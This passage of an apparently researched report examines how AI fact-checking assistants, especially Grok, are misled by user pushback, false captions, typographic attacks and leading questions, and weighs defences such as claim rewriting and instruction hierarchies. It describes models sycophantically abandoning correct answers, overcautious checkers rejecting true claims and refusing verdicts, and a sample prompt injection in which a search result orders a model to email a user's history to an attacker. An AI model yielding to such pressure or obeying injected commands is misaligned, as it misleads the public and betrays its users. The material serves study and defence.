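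In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models difficult academic questions and questions about safety. The user then spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it hadn't. Every message began by asserting what "the correct answer" was, so a model couldn't use the form of a message to tell a correction from a falsehood.

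The table shows the results on the academic questions for four of the models:

| Model | Gave up right answers | Accepted corrections | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 85.3% | 34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 96.4% | 25 |
| Qwen2 7B | 67.8% | 85.0% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 |

Llama accepted nearly every correction, but it accepted falsehoods almost as readily, so its openness to correction showed little judgement. The difference between the two rates is a better sign of judgement, and GPT-4o had the largest. Even so, GPT-4o's accuracy on all the academic questions fell from 56% to 27% after three turns of misleading argument. The difference may also overstate the models' judgement, because they are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones and would give up the wrong ones more easily whatever the user said.

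Presenting evidence made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about 8 percentage points more likely to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong, so it did not improve their judgement. When the user only repeated an answer, the models gave up 32% of their right answers and accepted 78% of corrections, averaged over both kinds of questions. When the user presented evidence, they gave up 41% and accepted 86%. This is partly because of the test's design, since a language model wrote the misleading evidence to be convincing and the models had no way to check it.

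Resistance to changing answers also appeared without special training. On the safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only 12.5% of its right answers but accepted only 26.3% of corrections.

### When firmness pays

Tan and colleagues then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting false arguments, and another on both these and examples of accepting true ones. On the academic questions, the first version accepted far fewer true arguments as well as fewer false ones, while the second stayed closer to the original model.

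How often the first verdict is right determines which version would make the better fact-checker. Suppose users challenge every verdict, arguing for a falsehood when the assistant is right and for the truth when it is wrong. If the first verdict is right with probability *c*, and the assistant gives up right answers at rate *f* and accepts corrections at rate *a*, its final accuracy is *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*a*. The last two columns apply this formula to a well-documented subject, where 90% of first verdicts are right, and to the first hour of a news story, where perhaps 30% are.

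| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Gave up right answers | Accepted corrections | Final accuracy, 90% right at first | Final accuracy, 30% right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 13% | 70% |
| Trained to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 86% | 38% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 73.5% | 89.4% | 33% | 71% |

The resistant version does far better than the original on settled subjects and far worse on breaking news. It does better overall once about half of the first verdicts are right. The balanced version matches the original on breaking news but gives up most of its right answers on settled subjects. Balanced training worked much better on the safety questions, where the model kept 86% of its right answers and accepted 70% of corrections.

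The assumption about users favors the pliable versions, because on breaking news many people who challenge a wrong verdict will be pushing a different falsehood. If only half of the challenges to wrong verdicts were true corrections, and the original model accepted the false ones just as readily, its 70% would fall to about 36%. The resistant version would end at about 33%, so pliability would offer almost no advantage.

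An assistant should therefore be more willing to revise a verdict that rests on a few posts from the past hour than one backed by court rulings or decades of measurement. It should also give more weight to a link to an official notice, which it can check, than to repetition, claimed expertise or fear, which provide almost no evidence.

None of the tests of factual questions let the model look anything up, so a challenged model could rely only on its memory or the user's claims. Grok can search again when someone disputes its answer, and Mei and colleagues saw it do so when users corrected it about recent events. Searching again is better than holding firm or giving way, provided the search finds more than the posts that misled the user.

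## Misleading captions and text on images

Someone who posts a picture with a false caption can steer Grok without repeatedly arguing with it, because the caption is in its context every time another user asks whether the post is true.

Posts with misleading captions or text take three forms, and each needs a different check. A false caption misstates what a real, unaltered picture shows, or where or when it was taken, so the assistant has to trace the picture to its origin. Text laid over an image, such as an invented place name or a broadcaster's banner, becomes part of the picture and is copied with it, so the assistant has to find a version without the text. The third form is a fabricated screenshot of a news page, like the fake New York Post headlines that a parody account showed Grok. Reading the text correctly doesn't show that the article is real, so the assistant has to check whether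 the newspaper published it.

### How a model reads a picture

A language model processes text as lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words. To let it process images too, developers add a vision encoder, a separate network that cuts each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The LLaVA family of open models, for example, has used an encoder that takes images 336 pixels square and cuts them into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches per image. The language model then processes the patches and the caption as one sequence.

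Developers often train the encoder on pictures paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, learned to give a picture and its description similar lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the lists *u* and *v* point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To name the object in a photograph, software compares the photograph's list with the lists for labels such as "clock" and "taxi" and chooses the label with the most similar list.

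CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a picture of a word can end up close to a picture of the thing it names. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units in CLIP that respond to both. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes the best-known case, in which CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI named these "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper.

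CLIP could only pick the closest label, but an assistant also has a language model, which can in principle work out that a note on an apple doesn't change what the object is.

### Handwritten labels on current models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested how much the language model helps. Nine people photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. The 1,162 pictures cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made two copies of each picture, one with the writing covered up and one with the same word typed in. They then asked each assistant what the picture showed, with the object and the word on the note as the two options.

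| Model | Writing covered up | Handwritten label |
|---|---|---|
| The vision encoder in the LLaVA models, on its own | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The encoder on its own named the word on the note about twice as often as the object, which is worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Both LLaVA models use that encoder, and the larger one recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that a stronger language model can often correct the encoder's mistakes. The weakest assistant, a LLaVA model built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, lost 59 points. Across 99 encoders tested without a language model, handwritten labels lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and typed labels by 36. Larger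 notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

GPT-4o's loss of under 3 points is encouraging, but a sticky note reading "taxi" beside a clock is easy to recognize as misleading. A false banner on a news picture usually names a plausible place or event. The test also forced a choice between two answers, whereas a model doing a fact-check can answer that the text and the picture disagree.

### False text beside a picture

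Several experiments have tested whether models rely on captions more than on the pictures themselves. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and webpages. They asked each question with the picture alone, then with added text that was accurate, false or irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the accurate and false versions so that someone could answer from the text without the picture. The prompt warned the ten models that the text might contain errors.

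To measure which source a model followed, Deng and colleagues used only questions where its answer from the picture alone differed from its answer from the text alone. The text preference ratio is the number of final answers that followed the text divided by the number that followed either source. The table shows results for six of the models on ordinary photographs.

| Model | Correct, picture only | Correct, with false text | Text preference ratio |
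|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% |

Qwen2-VL-7B had the best visual perception of the six models, and its accuracy fell 35 points, although its ratio was about the same as GPT-4o's. Accuracy is a better measure than the ratio, which leaves out answers that match neither source. A model can therefore score well on the ratio and still answer wrongly because of false text.

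For webpages, the text was the page's underlying code, where phishing sites can put another company's name. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet identified the brand from the screenshot as accurately as before, but the accuracy of one open model, Molmo, fell from 87% to 41%.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, used a stricter baseline. Of 2,000 questions about photographs, they kept only the 920 that all 11 models had answered correctly, so every later mistake was a change from a correct answer. A user then told the model that a particular wrong answer was right. In one photograph the highest bird was in flight, but the user insisted that it was sitting, citing its folded wings and the lack of motion blur.

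After one message, the models kept an average of 51.7% of their correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6%, GPT-4o 69.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 27.4% and GPT-4o mini 16.3%. GPT-4o kept 80% to 87% when the message offered reasons, claimed expertise or appealed to emotion, but only 26% when the user simply repeated the false answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was trained to follow instructions. "The answer should be sitting" can read like an order, and "we think the answer is X" like a request to report what "we" think.

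The results are striking because the 920 questions were easy, but they probably overstate the effect of captions. The false text came from the person asking the question, while captions usually come from someone else, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

### Why the words can win

Deng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on training data. Developers usually build a vision-language model on a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. Let *N* be the number of text-only training examples and *M* the number that include pictures. Under certain assumptions, the upper limit on the model's expected error with pictures includes the term *ε* × *N*/(*N* + *M*), where *ε* represents the mismatch between the two kinds of data. For text alone, the term is *ε* × *M*/(*N* + *M*). If 95% of the examples are text only, the term for pictures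 is 19 times as large. A higher upper limit doesn't prove a larger error, however, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Two of their experiments bear more directly on fact-checking. In one, placing the text before the picture made the model Phi-3.5 rely more on the text, so an assistant's handling of a caption may depend partly on how its operator arranges the context. In the other, models usually gave the answer from whichever source they were more confident about. For many news photographs, that source is the text, because the picture can't answer the question.

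### An old photograph with a new date

Suppose a town floods, and someone posts a photograph of a flooded high street with the caption "our high street this morning". The photograph is real but shows another town in 2019. The model can see brown water, parked cars and brick shopfronts, but none of these reveal the date. News reports confirm that the town flooded this morning, but not that the photograph shows that flood. Similarly, the fake video that misled Grok was not made any more authentic by real reports of Iranian strikes. If the model can't trace the photograph, the caption is its only source for the date.

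Accepting the caption is not unreasonable, since many captions are true. Suppose that of 1,000 such posts, 700 show the actual flood and 300 are old photographs. If nothing in a picture distinguishes the two, the probability that the caption is true stays at 70%. But suppose the picture shows bare trees although it is July, as do 150 of the old photographs and only 14 of the new ones. The probability that the caption is true falls to 14 in 164, or about 9%, but a model that overlooks the trees will still put it at 70%.

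A real case resembles the first situation. According to Full Fact, three Gemini models and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 as the march of the same name in May 2026. One of the Gemini models repeated the mistake after Full Fact published a correction. Two marches by the same movement may look much alike, so a viewer without the original post would also struggle to tell them apart.

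An earlier copy of a photograph can prove its caption false, since a photograph already online in 2019 can't show something that happened this morning. Reverse image search looks for earlier copies by comparing the photograph's colours, shapes and textures with a database of known pictures. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, most chatbots instead describe the picture in words and search for that description, which can fit many photographs. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, probably because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

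Failing to find a copy of an image proves much less than finding one. GPT-5 labeled a real Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that its search had found no copy in the press.

### A contradiction in plain sight

A caption that conflicts with something visible should be easier to reject. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, X users shared a video and said it showed Karachi's port after an attack by the Indian navy. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that it showed Philadelphia after a plane crash earlier that year. A sign for Dunkin', the American doughnut chain, was visible in the video.

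Grok mentioned the Dunkin' sign and warned of a "possible unrelated frame", but still said that the video "likely shows the aftermath of Indian missile strikes in Pakistan". It named different Pakistani cities from those in the post, so it didn't simply copy the post. It apparently interpreted the footage to fit the day's news and gave little weight to the one piece of contrary evidence. Dunkin' shops are common in Philadelphia and would be very surprising in a Pakistani war zone, so the sign should have far outweighed the caption and the news reports combined.

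Models can also give too much weight to text that appears in an image by chance. In tests that CJR describes, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed Grok an Associated Press photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia. Grok correctly noticed the European licence plates and architecture, but one person's T-shirt read "Venice Beach", and Grok concluded that the floods were in Venice, Italy. A human fact-checker would have known that people wear such shirts everywhere.

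### Tests on news pictures

The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked them to confirm that each was real and to name its place, date and source. The chatbots gave the correct location, date and photographer in 14 of 280 queries (5%). GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. The chatbots identified places more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers. Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated.

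These pictures had no false captions, so the test measures what an assistant can establish on its own. It can establish so little that a caption would often be its only source for the date. *M4FC* (2025), a dataset of pictures that professional fact-checkers had investigated, supports the same conclusion. The best scores among the models tested were 45.0% for locating a picture and 30.3% for dating it.

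Assistants are better at working out where a picture was taken than when. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports 500 location tests that the investigative group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. One ChatGPT model beat Google Lens, Google's image search tool, but Lens beat most of the other models. An assistant may therefore have a fair chance of catching a caption that gives the wrong country, but a much poorer chance of catching one that changes only the year.

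Full Fact's trial, which asked chatbots neutral questions about claims in circulation, provides the most useful evidence on false captions for news pictures. The errors it lists include 33 that the chatbots made before Full Fact published its own articles. Six of these concerned text alone, 14 involved fabricated or edited pictures or videos, and 13 involved footage that was genuine, or came from a game or television drama, but that a post had put in a false context. Grok made mistakes on seven of those 13, for instance by accepting footage of a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast.

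In most of the 13 cases, at least one chatbot repeated the false setting. In others, a chatbot replaced it with another wrong one. For example, a post claimed that a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia was taken in Crimea, and one Gemini model said it came from the 2023 Burning Man festival in Nevada.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel and had given the model links to social media posts instead of the image files. A model that received only a link might have seen the post's words but not the picture, in which case some of these errors don't show how the model weighs captions against images. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website had debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But by then the website may have been able to find Full Fact's corrections.

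### Which of Grok's errors came from captions

A test could isolate a caption's effect on Grok by showing it the same picture with no caption, a true caption and a false caption. News reports don't include that comparison, but they show whether Grok's answer agreed with the post. The table sorts eight of Grok's errors by whether it did.

| What the picture showed | What the post said | Grok's answer | Likely kind of error |
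|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash in Philadelphia | Attack on Karachi's port | Indian strikes on Pakistan | Misleading caption |
| Clip possibly taken from a video game | India shoots down a Pakistani jet | "Likely depicts this event" | Misleading caption |
| Fire in Saudi Arabia, 2022 | Fire in Tel Aviv | Fire in Tel Aviv | Misleading caption |
| Indian MP reciting a Sanskrit hymn | All MPs should recite the constitution's preamble like this | She is reciting the preamble | Misread a harmless caption |
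| Girl seeking food in Gaza, July 2025 | Gaza | Yazidi girl in Iraq, 2014 | Failure to recognise the picture |
| Emaciated girl in Gaza, 2025 | Gaza | Yemen, almost seven years earlier | Failure to recognise the picture |
| Man removing a manhole cover in Mumbai | An illegal Bangladeshi migrant | A fatal road-rage attack elsewhere in the city | Failure to recognise the picture |
| Deepfake of Australia's prime minister | He cancels all Pakistani visas | Authentic | Failure to detect a fake |

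Only the first three are clear cases of a false caption misleading an assistant. For the jet video, Grok cited Indian news reports that a jet had been shot down as evidence about the clip, though they were not. The MP's case is stranger because nobody was lying. The poster wished that all MPs could recite the preamble, and Grok apparently based its answer on that wish instead of the recording.

With the Gaza photographs, Grok made the opposite error and rejected true captions. EBU Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger crisis* quotes Grok's reply that the first photograph showed "a Yazidi girl fleeing ISIS violence on a truck" near Sinjar on 10 August 2014. Spanish public television's fact-checkers confirmed that the photograph was taken at a food distribution point in Gaza City. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* found Reuters photographs of Yazidi refugees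 from 2014, including girls who vaguely resemble the one in Gaza, but no match. The most likely explanation, as with the mistaken kitchen, is that Grok took a similar description for a match.

According to an AFP story in Al-Monitor (2025), Grok confidently placed the second photograph in Yemen, although Omar al-Qattaa had taken it in Gaza for AFP. People then accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* (Atkinson, 2025) traced a similar rumour about an Associated Press photograph to Grok, which had replied that the photograph showed a child in Yemen in 2016.

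The Sun Malaysia reports that Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, made the same error as Grok and placed the AFP photograph in Yemen. Two assistants may make the same mistake, so asking a second one is a weak check on the first.

An assistant should give a caption the weight that its author's record and the visible evidence justify, and say that the date is unconfirmed when nothing besides the caption supports it. Distrusting captions by default can cause errors, because Grok would have been right about the Gaza photographs if it had trusted their captions.

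### Visual mistakes in late 2026

Leading models now read pictures far better than GPT-4o did, but they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, about a fifth of which are public. The questions were based on tasks that at least one model had failed. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

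Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This matters for fact-checking because a person who asks about a photograph usually asks once and can't tell whether the model got it right on that try.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) examined 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at questions that call for intuitive judgements about pictures. It attributes 53% of the failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong inferences about what the picture implies. The two most common mistakes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Where five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Grok and Le Chat's shared error over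 Yemen fits this pattern.

The missed cue is the more serious of the two for anyone checking a caption. In the flood example, the bare trees were the only evidence in the picture against the false date, so a model that misses them has no visual basis for rejecting that date.

*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) gives an example of a simple misleading cue. In one picture, a person's head faced the camera but their eyes were turned to the left. When asked where the person was looking, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three leading Chinese models each answered "toward the observer" all three times. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not estimate how common the mistake is.

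These three benchmarks measure how well models interpret images without false captions or other misleading cues, so they can't show whether the newest models still trust text over images as often as the 2025 models did.

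## Defences and what they cost

An operator's software can defend a verdict against steering by rewriting the question before the model answers, labelling or ranking the material the model reads, comparing several answers, or letting the model decline to give a verdict. Each measure blocks only some kinds of steering, and most make the assistant worse on some honest requests.

### Restating the claim neutrally

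The obvious defence against a leading question is to rewrite it as a plain request for a verdict before the model answers. "Why did the mayor cancel the flood-defence budget?" becomes a question about whether the mayor cancelled it, and the model answers only that. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, uses a suitable template: "Is the following statement true?", followed by the statement. Rewriting removes the presupposition, along with any tag, stated belief or demand for a one-word reply. Experiments by Dubois and colleagues suggest this would help, because the models they tested were far less sycophantic when a view came as a neutral question than when the user asserted it.

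Restating a claim does not remove misleading context from the thread, search results or pictures. It could help when a user argues over several turns, if the software reduces each message to the disputed claim. But software that removes "everyone knows she did it" might also remove evidence, such as a link to a council notice.

The rewriter is also a language model and can alter the claim, as it did with a small share of the claims that De Lima and colleagues restated. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) measured how rewriting affects verdicts. With a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, one measure of accuracy fell from 61.0% to 55.7% under the most harmful of five rewriting prompts, and two other models lost two to three points at worst. The prompts imitated everyday uses of AI rewriting, so a prompt written to preserve the claim might do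 less harm.

Restating a request can also lead the assistant to answer the wrong question. Someone who asks whether the mayor's rival believes she cancelled the budget wants to know what the rival believes, not whether the mayor cancelled it. Models already confuse these two questions without a rewriter. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that models asked about a user's stated belief tended to check whether the belief was true. A single added instruction reduced the confusion, but software that cuts every request down to a bare claim would cause it whenever a user asks about someone's belief.

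### Splitting a claim into questions

A neutral restatement of a claim would keep any assumption the claim contains. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model might look for a Bollywood winner without noticing that the first Oscars took place in 1929.

In this method, a model first splits the claim into questions, such as "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" It then rewrites each question to remove its assumptions, so this one becomes "Was there an Oscar in 1928? If so, did a Bollywood film win it? If so, which one?" Finally, a reasoning model judges the claim using the questions and the evidence.

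Roy Dipta and Ferraro report improvements of 2 to 5%. They tested scientific claims (BioNLI) and Wikipedia claims (WiCE) under three differently worded sets of instructions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts supported and refuted claims equally.

| Claims | Instructions | Direct verdict | Split into questions | Presuppositions also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | First version | 73.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
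| Scientific | Second version | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Scientific | Taken from earlier work | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Wikipedia | First version | 76.4% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
| Wikipedia | Second version | 73.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Wikipedia | Taken from earlier work | 80.7% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Most of the gain came from splitting the claim. Removing presuppositions added at most one point, and on the Wikipedia claims it made two of the three results worse. But the method made verdicts on scientific claims depend less on how the instructions were worded, narrowing the gap between the best and worst wordings from 5.2 points to 1.8.

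This is indirect evidence about steering, because nobody was trying to mislead the model and the researchers supplied the evidence. They also did not check by hand that the final questions were free of presuppositions. For claims whose parts were already known, the questions covered about 89% of the parts, so a false detail in the rest could go unchecked. The answers also depend on the sources, so if the only source is a forged council minute, better questions will bring out more of its false details.

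### False alarms

A checker that looks for false assumptions will sometimes object to true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (August 2026), Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models on four sets of questions, some with false assumptions and some without. In almost all settings, the methods that caught more false assumptions did worse on ordinary questions.

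They traced the problem to the fact-checkers, which tended to reject whatever they could not prove. On questions built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, Gemini with web search rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false assumptions but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

Wang and colleagues then asked how often false assumptions occur in practice. In a sample of 100 real conversations with chatbots, they found them in about 13% of questions, though so small a sample is compatible with anything from about 8% to 21%. They scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the two kinds of question accordingly:

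overall score = 0.13 × (score with a false assumption) + 0.87 × (score without one)

To break even overall, a method has to gain about 6.7 points on questions with false assumptions for every point it loses on the others (0.87 ÷ 0.13). None of the methods did. Answering the question directly scored best overall, and first asking the model whether the question contained a false assumption scored worst on all four sets.

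Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false assumption, and a checker catches 90% of these but wrongly objects to 10% of the rest. It makes 45 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones, so 68% of its objections are mistaken. If the assistant would accept every false assumption without the checker, it would make 50 errors. With the checker, it makes 100 errors, made up of the 95 mistaken objections and the 5 false assumptions that the checker misses.

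| False assumptions per 1,000 questions | Share caught | Wrong objections to sound questions | Share of objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 66% |
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 17% |
| 130 | 90% | 10% | 43% |
| 130 | 94% | 24% | 63% |

The last row uses Gemini's rates on the Wikidata questions. Cutting false alarms to 1% improves the result in the first row far more than catching every false assumption, which barely improves it.

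A mistaken objection in a public thread can lead readers to believe that a real event did not happen, as when Grok rejected accurate captions on photographs from Gaza. The checker could do less damage by objecting only when it finds evidence against an assumption, and otherwise calling the assumption unconfirmed. On breaking news, though, it would call nearly every assumption unconfirmed.

### Asking in several wordings

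An operator can instead ask the model about the claim in several wordings and report any disagreement. This exposes verdicts that depend on phrasing. *FramingQA* found that a model can have good accuracy on each wording and still give inconsistent answers across them.

If each of three wordings gave a wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if the model makes the same mistakes under all three, the rate stays at 10%. The models Kim and colleagues tested were closer to this, since they kept failing on the same cases.

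Agreement across repeated runs can also reflect a stable bias. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about how evolution favours helping relatives and stretched them into an ethnonationalist claim that migration erodes a people's genes. Grok 4 Fast gave it exactly 70 in all 20 runs, which would have made the score look dependable, but models from other companies averaged between 15 and 45.

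A model's answers can also differ between honest wordings of a question. Parikh's three neutral wordings drew very different rates of "yes", although those questions were about personal decisions, from cat names to job offers, and had no correct answer. Part of the older models' agreement also came from a habit of saying "yes", since much of it disappeared when letters replaced the words "yes" and "no". It would therefore be sensible to ask about the opposite claim as well, such as whether the mayor kept the budget, because a model that says "yes" to both has not given a usable verdict.

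Asking a question three times roughly triples the computation and adds delay if the questions run one after another. Bobek and colleagues already measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes for Grok's replies in 2025. According to PolitiFact, Grok's replies are often under 450 characters, which leaves little room to explain that the answer varied.

### Marking material as unverified

The easiest defence to add against planted context and persuasion is a line in the system prompt telling the model to check users' claims. One baseline in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* is a message of this kind, which tells the model to treat users' claims "as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree", and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

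xAI has used similar wording and removed some of it. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce edits to the prompt behind the "Ask Grok" function in July 2025. On 15 July, xAI deleted the line "You never parrot the crap from context". The same passage allowed dry humour and vulgarity, which may be why it went. Neumann and colleagues also observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their system prompts do.

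Warnings work inconsistently. In Jeripity Venkata's test, telling models to use their own knowledge because a document might contain errors worked far better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on DeepSeek V3. In the image experiment by Deng and colleagues, a warning did not stop false text from misleading GPT-4o mini. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews prompts and other remedies for sensitivity to wording and calls their protection "only partial or setting-specific".

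Instructing an assistant on X to rely on its own knowledge also fails on breaking news, where it most needs help, because its training data doesn't cover that day's events. If the model discounts whatever users tell it, it rejects true corrections along with false ones.

Giving the model good evidence may help more than warning it about bad evidence. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that grounding, which usually means supplying reference material, reduced sycophancy on medical questions in single exchanges and longer conversations. The type of question affected sycophancy more than the choice of model did. Sycophancy reached 16.6% on epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories, so an operator might focus its checks on the subjects where its assistant is most sycophantic.

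### Ranking instructions

Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions to defend against commands hidden in pages and posts. In an illustration from a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, reproduced by Neumann and colleagues, the system prompt has the highest privilege, followed by the user's message, the model's own output and the results of tools such as web search. The user in the example asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night. One search result contains a command to email the user's conversation history to an attacker, and another gives the score. The model should ignore the command and report the score, because it follows a lower-ranked instruction only when that instruction is consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

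The attack rates reported earlier suggest that this often works but not reliably, although other safeguards also affect them.

Ranking instructions by source determines which commands a model obeys, so it doesn't stop a forged council minute, which contains no command, from misleading the model. It also places the user above the search results, so it offers no protection against a user who demands a particular answer.

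Ranking instructions by their source works only if the software keeps the sources apart. Elifuzz's collection of system prompts includes a copy of an older prompt for Grok's replies on X, which puts the user's question, the analysis of the post and xAI's instructions in one template. If the model received that template as a single message, a hidden command that survived into the analysis would have had the same rank as xAI's instructions.

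The operator's mistakes also get the highest rank, as xAI's July 2025 instruction to reflect a post's tone did.

### Grok's rule on forced formats

The Grok 4 prompt in xAI's public repository had a rule that dealt directly with demands for a yes or no. Under this rule, if a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan response, Grok "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" and give a truth-seeking, non-partisan view. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces the prompt.

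The rule is narrow. It would cover a demand for a one-word answer on whether a president was right to order an air strike, since that is a political opinion. It does not clearly cover the fake New York Post headlines, because whether a student staged an attack on her own door is a question of fact. It also does not apply to a demand for a one-word answer about vaccines or a plane crash, unless the model decides that the question is political. The word "may" means that Grok is allowed, but not required, to break the format.

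Later prompts appear to have dropped the rule. It is missing from elifuzz's copy of a Grok 4.2 prompt, dated 17 February 2026, and seemingly from a copy dated December 2025. These are third-party copies of the chat assistant's prompts, so they don't show which prompt the public reply bot now uses. xAI's repository includes prompts for both, but Willison criticised the company in July 2025 for updating it by hand, so a published prompt can lag behind the one in use.

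Grok's behaviour in early 2026 is consistent with not having the rule. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes screenshots shared on X. Asked for a yes or no on whether Donald Trump was right to authorise the strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no", while Claude and Gemini said the matter was too nuanced. Asked the same way whether Trump was racist, Grok answered "no" and the other three declined the format. Musk's supporters chose these examples to flatter Grok, and nobody ran a controlled test. But Musk praised Grok as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" on such a question, which suggests a commercial reason not to enforce the rule.

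The Grok 4.2 prompt has a related gap. It instructs Grok to push back on a user's correction when Grok is confident of its facts, except on political queries, even though political claims are among those that users most want to argue about.

Even a rule in the prompt may not determine what the model does. Grok 4's prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes logs in which the model searched for Musk's opinions on abortion and the First Amendment.

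### Declining to give a verdict

An assistant can also say that it will not or cannot decide. In the study by Scarso and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist statement in all 15 runs on its website, explaining that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility, but rated it 25 every time through the developer interface. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and 3 of 20 in February 2026. The next versions of both models stopped refusing.

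Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any score puts the statement on the same scale as established science. This is a good reason not to score the statement, but a weaker reason not to say whether it is true. Evolutionary biologists largely reject it, and someone who asks deserves to be told that.

Declining makes more sense when the evidence is missing, provided the assistant can tell that it is. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 20 of 100 claims and declines the 25 it is least sure about. If those include 12 of the 20 errors, it gets 8 of the remaining 75 wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to 11%, but it also withholds 13 correct verdicts. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 25 will include about 5 errors. Its error rate will then stay at 20%, and it will withhold 20 correct verdicts. On questions with false premises, the five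 models in the abstention study were close to the second case.

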